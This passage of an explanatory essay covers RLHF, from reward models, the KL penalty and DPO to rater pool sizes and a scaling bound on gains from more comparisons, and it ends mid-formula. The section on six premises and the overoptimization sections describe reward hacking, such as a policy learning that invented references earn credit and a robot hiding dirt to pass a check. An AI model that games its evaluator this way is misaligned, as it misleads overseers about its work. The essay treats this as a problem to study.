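# Training AI on learned copies of human ratings: how far a small pool of raters can guide a widely used system

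## How a language model is trained on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

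The modern form of this method comes from work at OpenAI and DeepMind on video games and simulated robots. A system learning these tasks by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than people can grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and trained a separate network to predict the answers. That network then graded the system's practice. They used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a scoring rule by hand.

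A language model starts out as a predictor of text. From a vast body of writing it learns which words tend to follow which, and that skill is not the same as answering a request well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI narrowed the gap for GPT-3, its language model of the time. They hired a team of about 40 people, had them write good answers to a sample of requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This gave them a starting model that at least attempts what the user asks. Three stages follow from there. (Papers on RLHF often count the imitation as a stage of its own and run the first two of these together.)

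### Raters compare two answers

Suppose a user wants a short note asking a neighbour to keep the dog quiet at night. The starting model writes two versions. Answer A is three friendly sentences that mention the barking after eleven and suggest a chat. Answer B fills a page and ends with a threat to call the council. A rater, meaning anyone whom a developer pays or asks to judge a model's outputs, reads both and picks A. The rater's judgment that A is better than B for this request is one comparison.

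Developers could ask raters to score each answer out of ten instead of comparing answers. But Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Some rating screens let the rater record how much better the preferred answer is, for instance on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers have commonly reduced this to a win or loss before training on it. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking contains a comparison for every pair of answers, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

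A single comparison carries little information. It shows that a rater preferred answer A to answer B, but both may be poor. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a careful choice among answers even when all of them are wrong. The comparison also doesn't show why the rater preferred A. The reason may have been its tone or its length, and only a large number of other comparisons can separate the two.

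### A reward model learns to predict the verdicts

In the second stage the developers build a stand-in for the rater. A reward model is a language model with its final layer changed so that it produces a single number instead of text. It takes in a request and an answer, and puts out a score. It is one kind of learned evaluator, the general term for any model that developers train or instruct to score outputs as people would. (Another kind, the AI judge, gives its verdict in words.)

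No rater ever supplied a score, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. Then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The expression on the right is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two notes have equal scores, d is 0 and the formula gives 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate a player's chance of winning from the difference between the two players' ratings.

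Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developers compute a loss, a measure of error:

loss = −log P(the choice that the rater made)

They then adjust the network in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. The table shows how the loss varies for our two notes.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that a rater picks A | Loss if the rater picked A | Loss if the rater picked B |
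|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Making a prediction more confident lowers the loss slightly when it is right and raises it sharply when it is wrong, so the best score difference is one that reflects how often people choose A. If 100 raters saw the two notes and 73 preferred the friendly one, the average loss would be lowest at a difference of almost exactly 1. In practice a developer does not need 100 ratings of one pair, because the same reward model reads and scores every answer. Training it on comparisons of apologies and complaint letters also changes its scores for notes about dogs.

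The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of −1 and −2, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point, which they did by shifting the scores until the answers written by their raters averaged 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given request changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. So if a note and a cake recipe both score 3, that does not mean that they are equally good, or that either is good.

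The formula also does not distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are each undecided. If 73 raters would always choose the friendly note and 27 would always choose the stern one, it gives the same 73% as it would for 100 raters who each choose the friendly note 73% of the time. It therefore treats a minority's consistent preference for stern notes as random variation. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted chance from rising above 95%, however far apart two scores are. This correction accounts for lapses of attention but does not separate one group of raters from another.

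### The policy practises against the reward model

The model that users will eventually talk to is called the policy. It begins as a copy of the starting model. In the third stage, the developers give the policy a request, it writes an answer, and the reward model scores that answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times.

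No rater takes part in the reinforcement learning stage, where the ratings of a few people begin to shape answers that those people never see. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer requests for this stage, none with human ratings. One request might be for a message to a flatmate about dirty dishes. Nobody has compared two such messages, but the reward model will probably score a short, friendly one above a long, threatening one, and the policy will shift toward writing the friendly kind.

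Training against the reward model can also go wrong. The reward model learned from the kind of text that the starting model writes, but a policy trained to score higher may start writing a different kind of text, for which the scores mean little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the worst symptoms as repeated text, sudden changes of language, too many special characters, and reasoning that can be followed but leads to a wildly wrong answer. This problem is called overoptimization, which means training so hard on the score that the quality it stands in for stops improving or declines.

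The common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each answer the policy writes, the developers divide the policy's probability of writing it by the starting model's, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, multiply it by a constant β (beta), and subtract the result from the score. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain note, the logarithm is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the note loses 0.23 points, which a modest gain in score can offset. With β at 1, it loses 2.3 points. The penalty is called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

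Rafailov and colleagues give an exact formula for the best policy under this trade-off. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model wrote our two notes equally often and A scores one point higher, then with β at 1 the best policy writes A about 2.7 times as often as B. With β at 0.5 the ratio is about 7.4, and with β at 0.1 it is roughly 22,000. A small β therefore makes the product almost certain to choose an answer that raters only mildly prefer. An answer that the starting model would never have written still has zero probability, whatever its score.

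Most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty as of 2026. But when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is known, developers can reward correctness directly and need no reward model. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that reasoning models trained this way often omitted the penalty, and that recent recipes for models that act as agents, including the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also leave it out. Lambert explains that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization. No program can check whether a note to a neighbour is tactful, so training a model to write one still relies on the learned score, with its weaknesses.

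Developers can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, refitting the reward model, and resuming training. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback during training, instead of all at the start, kept their system from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works in reverse, so a policy and its starting model together imply a set of scores. Each score is β times the logarithm of the same ratio as before, plus a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same request. The researchers put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the policy directly on the comparisons. For the neighbour's note, a training step makes A more likely and B less likely, and the change is larger when the policy currently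 ranks the two in the wrong order.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the second stage and the practice loop of the third. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the DPO formula keeps the KL penalty through the ratio to the starting model. DPO learns from the same human comparisons as the method with a reward model. A reward model is a separate network that extends the raters' judgments to new answers, and the policy learns from its scores. In DPO, nothing grades new answers during training, so the policy itself has to generalize from the rated pairs to unrated requests.

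### Two problems with one name

Researchers call the wider difficulty scalable oversight, a term they use for two different problems. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both: having people evaluate a system frequently is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the problem of limited human attention with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its designers would reward it according to how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend hours on every training run, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which a robot can pass by sweeping the mess under a rug. The paper proposes combining a small number of thorough inspections with a quicker signal, possibly a learned one, that predicts their results.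 RLHF has this structure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the examples people have labelled train the reward model, while the system uses unlabelled ones to refine its behaviour.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use "scalable oversight" differently, to mean the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They borrow an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a group of people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. The group might spend a week on each answer and still not know whether it was right.

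To study this, Bowman and colleagues picked tasks at which a model did better than typical participants working alone but still made frequent mistakes. One task was answering specialised exam questions, and the other was answering questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. People who could question an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided accuracy by up to 36. The trial was small, with results from four participants per task, and it used questions with known answers. The results suggest that a model's help can extend what people are able to judge, but they don't show how far it can do so when nobody knows the answers.

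More money helps with a shortage of raters' attention, but not much with raters' inability to judge some answers. A developer with a larger budget can buy more comparisons of notes to neighbours, but hiring ten times as many raters who cannot assess a medical answer will mostly produce more guesses. Using a few raters to guide a widely used system is a response to the shortage of attention. It still runs into the second problem wherever the raters would choose the worse answer, because a reward model learns to predict their choices, including their mistakes.

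## The argument that a few ratings can govern many answers

The argument that a few ratings can guide a very large number of answers goes back to Christiano and colleagues' work on games and simulated robots. They wrote that having people grade all of a system's practice would be "prohibitively expensive", and judged that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before training on it would be practical.

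The two other ways to teach the system demand more of people. An engineer can write a scoring rule, but it is hard to see how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rule that only roughly captures the goal can reward behaviour nobody wanted. A person can instead demonstrate the task, but this works poorly when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Someone who can do neither may still recognise a good attempt, so Christiano and colleagues asked people to do only that. They wanted a method that would work with non-experts.

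The argument is that having people judge everything a system does would be too expensive, but they can judge a sample. A network can learn from that sample to predict how they would judge the rest, and running it costs almost nothing. Using the network's predictions to train the system should therefore give roughly the same result as having people judge everything.

### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

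To test this, the researchers took tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the system. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips. Comparisons took an average of 3 to 5 seconds each, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The researchers also trained two other versions of each system. One learned from the true score in the usual way, and the other learned from comparisons made by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. The second version helps show how much performance was lost because there were few comparisons and how much was lost to human error in making them.

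On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to training on the true score, although the training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Ant task, people did clearly better than the program. Their instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently gave the system a more useful signal than the original score's bonus for staying upright. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, the system did slightly better than with the true score. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes success easier to find.

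The seven Atari games were harder, and the raters made 5,500 comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, training on only 3,300 of the program's comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert, training on the program's comparisons eventually reached that level, but more slowly. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout it never did, though the system still improved a good deal. On most of the games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer from the program. Christiano and colleagues list possible reasons for the human shortfall: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and contractors' uneven pace, which bunched the ratings around particular moments in training.

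With human ratings, the system never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, it did better with human ratings than with the true score. An untrained system drives at random and rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

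The researchers then trained behaviours for which no score existed. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in the game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers supplied these ratings themselves, so the results show how few ratings the method needs but not how well it works with hired raters.

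Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and the Atari figures are consistent with this. Raters compared 5,500 pairs of clips, and each clip covered 25 steps, for a total of 275,000 steps. That is about 0.55% of the 50 million steps the system took in training. At the speed raters saw the clips, all 50 million steps would last about 930 hours, and paying someone the US minimum wage to watch them would cost about $6,700. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of rating at that wage cost about $36 and that the computing for one run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of ratings further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as the raters.

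To get more out of each rating, the researchers trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. The results were mixed, and in some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little. For lack of time, one of the researchers replaced the contractors as the rater on two of the robotics tasks. A more serious limit on these results is that the raters were applying a standard someone else had written. For the one-legged robot, the instructions put movement to the right first and used height as a tiebreaker. For the Atari games, raters had to play for five minutes before they started rating, and the instructions listed what counted as good and bad play.

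Nobody can write such a list for tact. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF's methods to control theory, where success has a clear definition, and locates the main risk in applying them to language, where ideas of value are often vague. The 2017 experiments are good evidence that a network can extend a clear standard from a small sample to a large body of behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same with a standard people dispute.

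### From one experiment to a research programme

A year later, a group mostly at DeepMind proposed the same approach as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve, through a reward model, from learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning. The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

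They support the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of time with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because judging whether "yes" is correct is no easier than answering the question. They reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. That seems right for a mathematical proof, but it is less clear for a medical explanation, where an untrained reader may find a false account as convincing as a true one.

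Leike and colleagues propose using earlier systems to help evaluate later ones on tasks too complex for people to judge unaided. Suppose a user wants to train a model to write fantasy novels. Reading each novel in full would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user first trains these assistants on their simpler tasks by the same method, then judges the novel with their help. As the user repeats this over several generations, they do a smaller and smaller share of the evaluation, and the paper describes their feedback as "increasingly leveraged". The paper leaves open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next system, and does not promise that the approach will succeed.

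The paper also deliberately leaves open whose preferences the system should learn. It considers one system with one user, and describes the method as "agnostic" about ethics and about what the user prefers, as long as there is enough feedback. That is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but a chatbot has many users, and most of them never rate anything for the developer. Lambert and colleagues say the organisation that builds the product has to state whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

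### How far one comparison reaches in a chatbot

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If a team the size of GPT-3's, about 40 people, rated answers for today's users, each rater would have 30 million users. A team a hundred times larger would still leave 300,000 users per rater.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. If a person could judge each reply in one minute, judging all of them would take about 44 million hours a day, or the work of some 5.5 million people on eight-hour shifts. A million comparisons at a minute each would take under 17,000 hours in total, about a year's work for eight people.

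If those million comparisons shaped every reply, each comparison would bear on about 2,600 replies a day, or roughly 960,000 over a year. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, each step that raters saw stood for about 180 steps of play. The message count is from 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. People also tend to send more messages over time. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month.

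These ratios measure reach, not control, because a model's behaviour also depends on the text it first learned from. Chatterji and colleagues list several other influences in the later stages of training, including examples of ideal answers, rewards from programs that know the correct answer, and safety constraints. The developer also writes the raters' instructions, so a rater who follows a rule against medical diagnoses is passing on the developer's judgment. Still, wherever the learned score guides the policy, a few ratings can affect an enormous number of conversations.

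### Six premises

The argument works for a chatbot only if the following six conditions are true. Each example shows how the conclusion can fail when only one of them is false.

1. The developer can afford enough comparisons. Suppose that comparing two answers about a commercial contract takes a lawyer three hours. Ten thousand comparisons would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 lawyers for a year. If the developer settles for 50 comparisons, the evaluator may learn little more than that lawyers like headings.

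2. The ratings are consistent and sincere. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison may stop reading and simply pick the longer answer. The evaluator then learns to reward length, and users get padded replies that the same rater, reading carefully, would have rejected.

3. The raters can tell better from worse. A parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child. One answer states the wrong dose with confidence, and the other gives the right dose and mentions some doubt. Raters who don't know the correct dose may honestly prefer the first, and a policy trained on their choices will learn to sound sure. The failure on Qbert may have been a milder case, since people could not follow what they were watching.

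4. The raters can stand for the users. A group of young raters may like a note to a neighbour that opens with a first name and a joke. A user writing to an elderly neighbour in a more formal community may find the same note rude. Neither is mistaken, and the evaluator may predict the raters perfectly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, so raters from one country would be a poor match for many of the people who use the product.

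5. The evaluator judges unseen cases as the raters would. Suppose that all the comparisons are in English and a user asks for a letter of condolence in Burmese. Raters who could read Burmese would reject a clumsy letter at once. The evaluator has seen no examples of what makes such a letter clumsy, and it may score it as highly as a graceful one.

6. The evaluator stays accurate when a policy is trained on it. In ordinary answers, a list of references may be a fair sign of careful work, and an evaluator that gives credit for references will usually be right. A policy that practises against that evaluator can discover that invented references earn the same credit. Christiano and colleagues met a problem of this kind in the runs where they collected no new ratings during training.

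Each of these premises may hold for some requests and fail for others. All six might hold for polite notes in English, while the third fails for medical questions and the fifth for letters in Burmese. A developer who measures the average quality of a chatbot's answers could miss these failures, because the requests for which the argument works may be far more common.

The 2017 experiments also tested the premises unevenly. They gave the first a good deal of support, at least for tasks that people can judge in a few seconds. They gave the last two some support, since the predictor graded unrated play and the system practised against it. But each predictor worked within a single game or robot task, and the raters kept supplying fresh comparisons. The fourth hardly arose, because a ball that got past the opponent's paddle in Pong was a point no matter who watched the clips.

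### A shared error spreads as far as good judgment

The method can tolerate a surprising number of rater mistakes with little effect on the finished system, if the mistakes are random. Suppose that raters compare a good answer with a bad one and 30% of them pick the bad one through lapses of attention. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of about 0.85 in favour of the good answer. If the starting model wrote both answers equally often and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, then the best policy writes the good answer about 4,800 times as often as the bad one.

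If 70% of raters instead choose the bad answer because it sounds more confident, the calculation is the same with the sign reversed. The evaluator scores the bad answer 0.85 points higher, and the best policy writes it about 4,800 times as often as the good one. Real training will not reach this exact optimum, but it moves the system toward it. The system ends up almost always giving the answer that 70% of raters preferred, whether they were right or wrong.

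The evaluator receives only the raters' choices, so it cannot distinguish a widely shared mistake from a widely shared insight. Adding raters from the same pool would not expose the mistake, and it may make the developer more confident in the ratings, because people who share a misconception agree with one another.

An error shared by the raters does more harm than the same mistake in a single person because so many people use the system. A thousand doctors will each have blind spots, but mostly different ones, and a patient who doubts one doctor can go to another. Someone who doubts a chatbot and asks again gets an answer from the same policy. If the shared error spoiled one reply in a thousand, about 2.6 million people a day would receive a bad answer at the 2025 rate of use, assuming each sent one message.

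A developer who finds an error can also correct it for every user at once by collecting new comparisons and training the model again, which is much quicker than retraining a thousand doctors. But someone who does not share the raters' mistake has to find the error first.

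## How many raters and comparisons are needed

The first premise is that a developer can afford enough comparisons. Published projects have used from about 20,000 to more than 200,000 comparisons, which a large AI company can easily pay for. It is harder to say how much a developer gains by buying more, and whether the number of raters matters.

### Pools from 40 people to several thousand

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 raters, who ranked answers to 33,207 prompts (the text a user sends to the model). Customers wrote about four-fifths of the prompts, and the raters wrote the rest. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers, so the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for the finished system, learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

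Those pairs carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Once a rater has put nine answers in order, the eight pairs of neighbours in the list settle the other 28. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt as a group. The 33,000 rankings are therefore a better measure of how much judging the raters did than the number of pairs.

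Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept their team of raters small. The raters worked full time and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room, which would be hard to run for thousands of people. To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to only one rater each.

A project can also get much of its data from only a few of its raters. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They hired 56 people, but the five most active supplied about half of the combined comparisons and recorded examples of good browsing.

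Later datasets drew on many more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a Meta dataset with raters in five countries, and compares it with HH, which Anthropic released in 2022, and PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations about values. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's dataset had more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with three to five people judging each pair.

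| Dataset | Judgments | Raters | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | 21,548 comparisons | 56 | 385 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,207 rankings | about 40 | 830 |
| HH (2022) | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | 1,473 |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | 18 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, each judged 3 to 5 times | over 6,400 | roughly 20 to 30 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | 65 |

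For the chatbots that most people use, the figures are less complete and come from leaks. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, they summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of possible replies. A week later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) cited an internal document stating that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Cox also reported that some contractors lost their jobs for using a chatbot to do the work.

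Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Neither company seems to have published how many raters or comparisons went into its current models. Nvidia's and Meta's figures are public because they released the data, but a released dataset may be only part of what a developer uses. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to judge outputs, even though they had the strongest models available to do it instead.

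The cost depends mostly on how long each judgment takes. Raters watching clips of simulated robots needed a few seconds. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues asked raters to check each claim in an answer against its references, and each comparison took about ten minutes. Their 21,548 comparisons therefore took about 3,600 hours. Meta paid its raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At those rates, the WebGPT comparisons would cost between $100,000 and $320,000, and 3.3 million comparisons of the same kind would cost between $15 million and $50 million. A leading developer could afford even the larger amount, so the benefit of the extra comparisons matters more than their cost.

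### A ceiling on the gain from more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a mathematical answer in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They distinguish the proxy reward, which is the learned evaluator's score and the one the policy is trained on, from the gold reward, which is the better standard the proxy is meant to match. The gain is how much the trained policy's average gold reward exceeds the starting model's.

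Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these responses suitable, and each response has the same probability p of being suitable. Raters compare M pairs, which the developer chooses without knowing the rewards or which prompts will come up later. The policy then picks a suitable response, and K limits how far its choices may move from the starting model's, measured as KL divergence. Whatever method the developer uses,

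gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where min means the smaller of the two terms, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well ratings carry over from one prompt to another. When p is 1, every rating is relevant to every prompt, and when p is 0.001, only one rated response in a thousand is relevant to any given prompt. The model makes more sense if a "response" is a general kind of answer rather than one exact text, since hardly any exact text would suit more than one prompt. A short, friendly request, for example, might suit both a note about a dog and a message about dirty dishes.

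The proof has one half for each term. For the first, imagine a policy that knows nothing about the rewards. On average it earns μ. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much another policy can improve on this average without moving far from the first policy's choices. For normally distributed rewards the limit is

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The limit is tightest when t is √(2K)/σ, and putting in that value gives σ√(2K).

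The second half comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The raters gave no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only the average reward, μ, from choosing one. At best, it finds the highest-reward response among those that are both rated and suitable, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The same calculation then works with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

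This second limit grows slowly for the same reason that the tallest person in a large crowd is not much taller than the tallest in a small one. If heights follow a normal distribution, the tallest of 100 people will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the tallest of 10,000 only about 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with large amounts of data and a large KL budget, a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. Their method picks a modest number of responses and compares every one with every other, so 33,000 comparisons cover 256 responses. The result holds even when raters make random errors, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

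If the developer lets the policy move any distance, K does not limit the gain, and the ceiling depends only on p and M.

| p | Ceiling with 33,000 comparisons | Ceiling with 3.3 million | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.71σ | 5.60σ | 19% |
| 0.001 | 2.90σ | 4.19σ | 45% |

Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by less than 50% in either case. The percentage increase is larger when ratings carry over poorly, but only because the ceiling starts lower. Even with 3.3 million comparisons, the developer whose ratings rarely carry over has a lower ceiling than the developer with 33,000 whose ratings always do. In the formula, p and M appear only as a product, so making each rating relevant to ten times as many prompts raises the ceiling exactly as much as collecting ten times as many ratings.

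A tight KL budget limits the benefit of collecting more ratings. When K is 5, the ceiling is about 3.2σ, and if p is 1, the first 74 comparisons are enough to reach it. Further ratings cannot raise the ceiling unless the developer also lets the policy move further from the starting model. Earlier experiments found that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and later falls. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow in line with ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the ratings and a larger one risks overoptimization.

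### A test with AI labels

To test whether real evaluators follow this pattern, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in place of human raters and treated its scores as the gold reward. They took 1,000 English prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each, and paired them up, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. The large model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

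The researchers tested each small reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. In the main test, the small model chose the answer it scored highest out of N, and the large model then scored that answer. They tried many values of N and recorded the best average score for each amount of training data.

The gain grew roughly as the square root of ln(M). For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line and 80% for a curve that grew with the square root of M. The larger models gave similar results, as did a second test that replaced the choice of one answer with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. When the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, the curve fit slightly less well, but the pattern remained.

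This is strong evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, plain ln(M) fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels contained errors. The researchers fitted a separate starting height and steepness for each curve, so they tested the shape of the growth but not the height of the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Because the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts rose together, the results do not show how much each contributed. A developer with money for 100,000 more comparisons could not tell from these results whether to spend it on new prompts or on more answers to the old ones.

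The experiment also matches the theory less closely than the curves suggest. The theory treats a response that nobody has rated as a complete unknown, but the small reward models chose well among test answers that were all new, because they had learned what good answers have in common. An evaluator that generalizes this way could in principle do better than a ceiling based on counting rated responses. The scores for individual prompts also did not closely follow a normal distribution. The bound is best taken as an explanation of why returns diminish, and the percentages in the table above as a guide to the size of the effect.

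The experiment also used no human ratings and trained no policy. A single large model supplied all the labels, so there was no disagreement between raters. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

In an older study with human raters, Nakano and colleagues similarly found that each doubling of the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. If that rate held, ten times as many comparisons would add about 6%. That gain may well be worth the money, but another 6% would require ten times as many comparisons again.

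### Comparisons of answers that are too alike

A large number of comparisons can still leave out what the developer most needs to learn. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the starting model writes only secular replies, raters never choose between the two, and collecting more comparisons will not reveal that people's preferences differ.

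Zhang and colleagues found this gap in all 21 language models they examined. They used a standard scheme from research on world values, which contrasts traditional with secular values, and concern for security with self-expression. Developers usually draw several answers at random from a model for raters to compare. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, in 60 to 80% of cases none of the four leaned towards traditional values, or none leaned towards security.

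They then measured the effect on training. Using prompts from PRISM, they had an AI judge pick whichever answer better fitted a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained models on those choices. When the answers were drawn at random in the usual way, the fine-tuned models fitted that value better than the original model only about as often as chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values. After training on choices among those answers, the fine-tuned models fitted the chosen value better than the original 70 to 90% of the time.

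The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so these percentages don't show how people would have rated the new models. Still, the variety of the answers made a large difference to the judge's scores when the number of prompts stayed the same. Making the answers more varied is also far cheaper than collecting a hundred times as many ratings, since it only requires changing the instruction that produces the answers.

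### More judgments from the same 40 people

The scaling law has no term for the number of raters. It assumes that every comparison reflects the same gold reward, so its predictions are the same whether one person or a thousand made the comparisons. That assumption is reasonable when there is a right answer, but less so when people's preferences differ.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often users prefer the shorter of two answers. One rater likes brevity and picks the short answer again and again. That rater's tenth choice adds less than a first choice by someone new, because it was partly predictable from the other nine. Survey statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent people who would give an equally precise estimate if each made one judgment. If every rater makes m judgments,

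effective sample = total judgments / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

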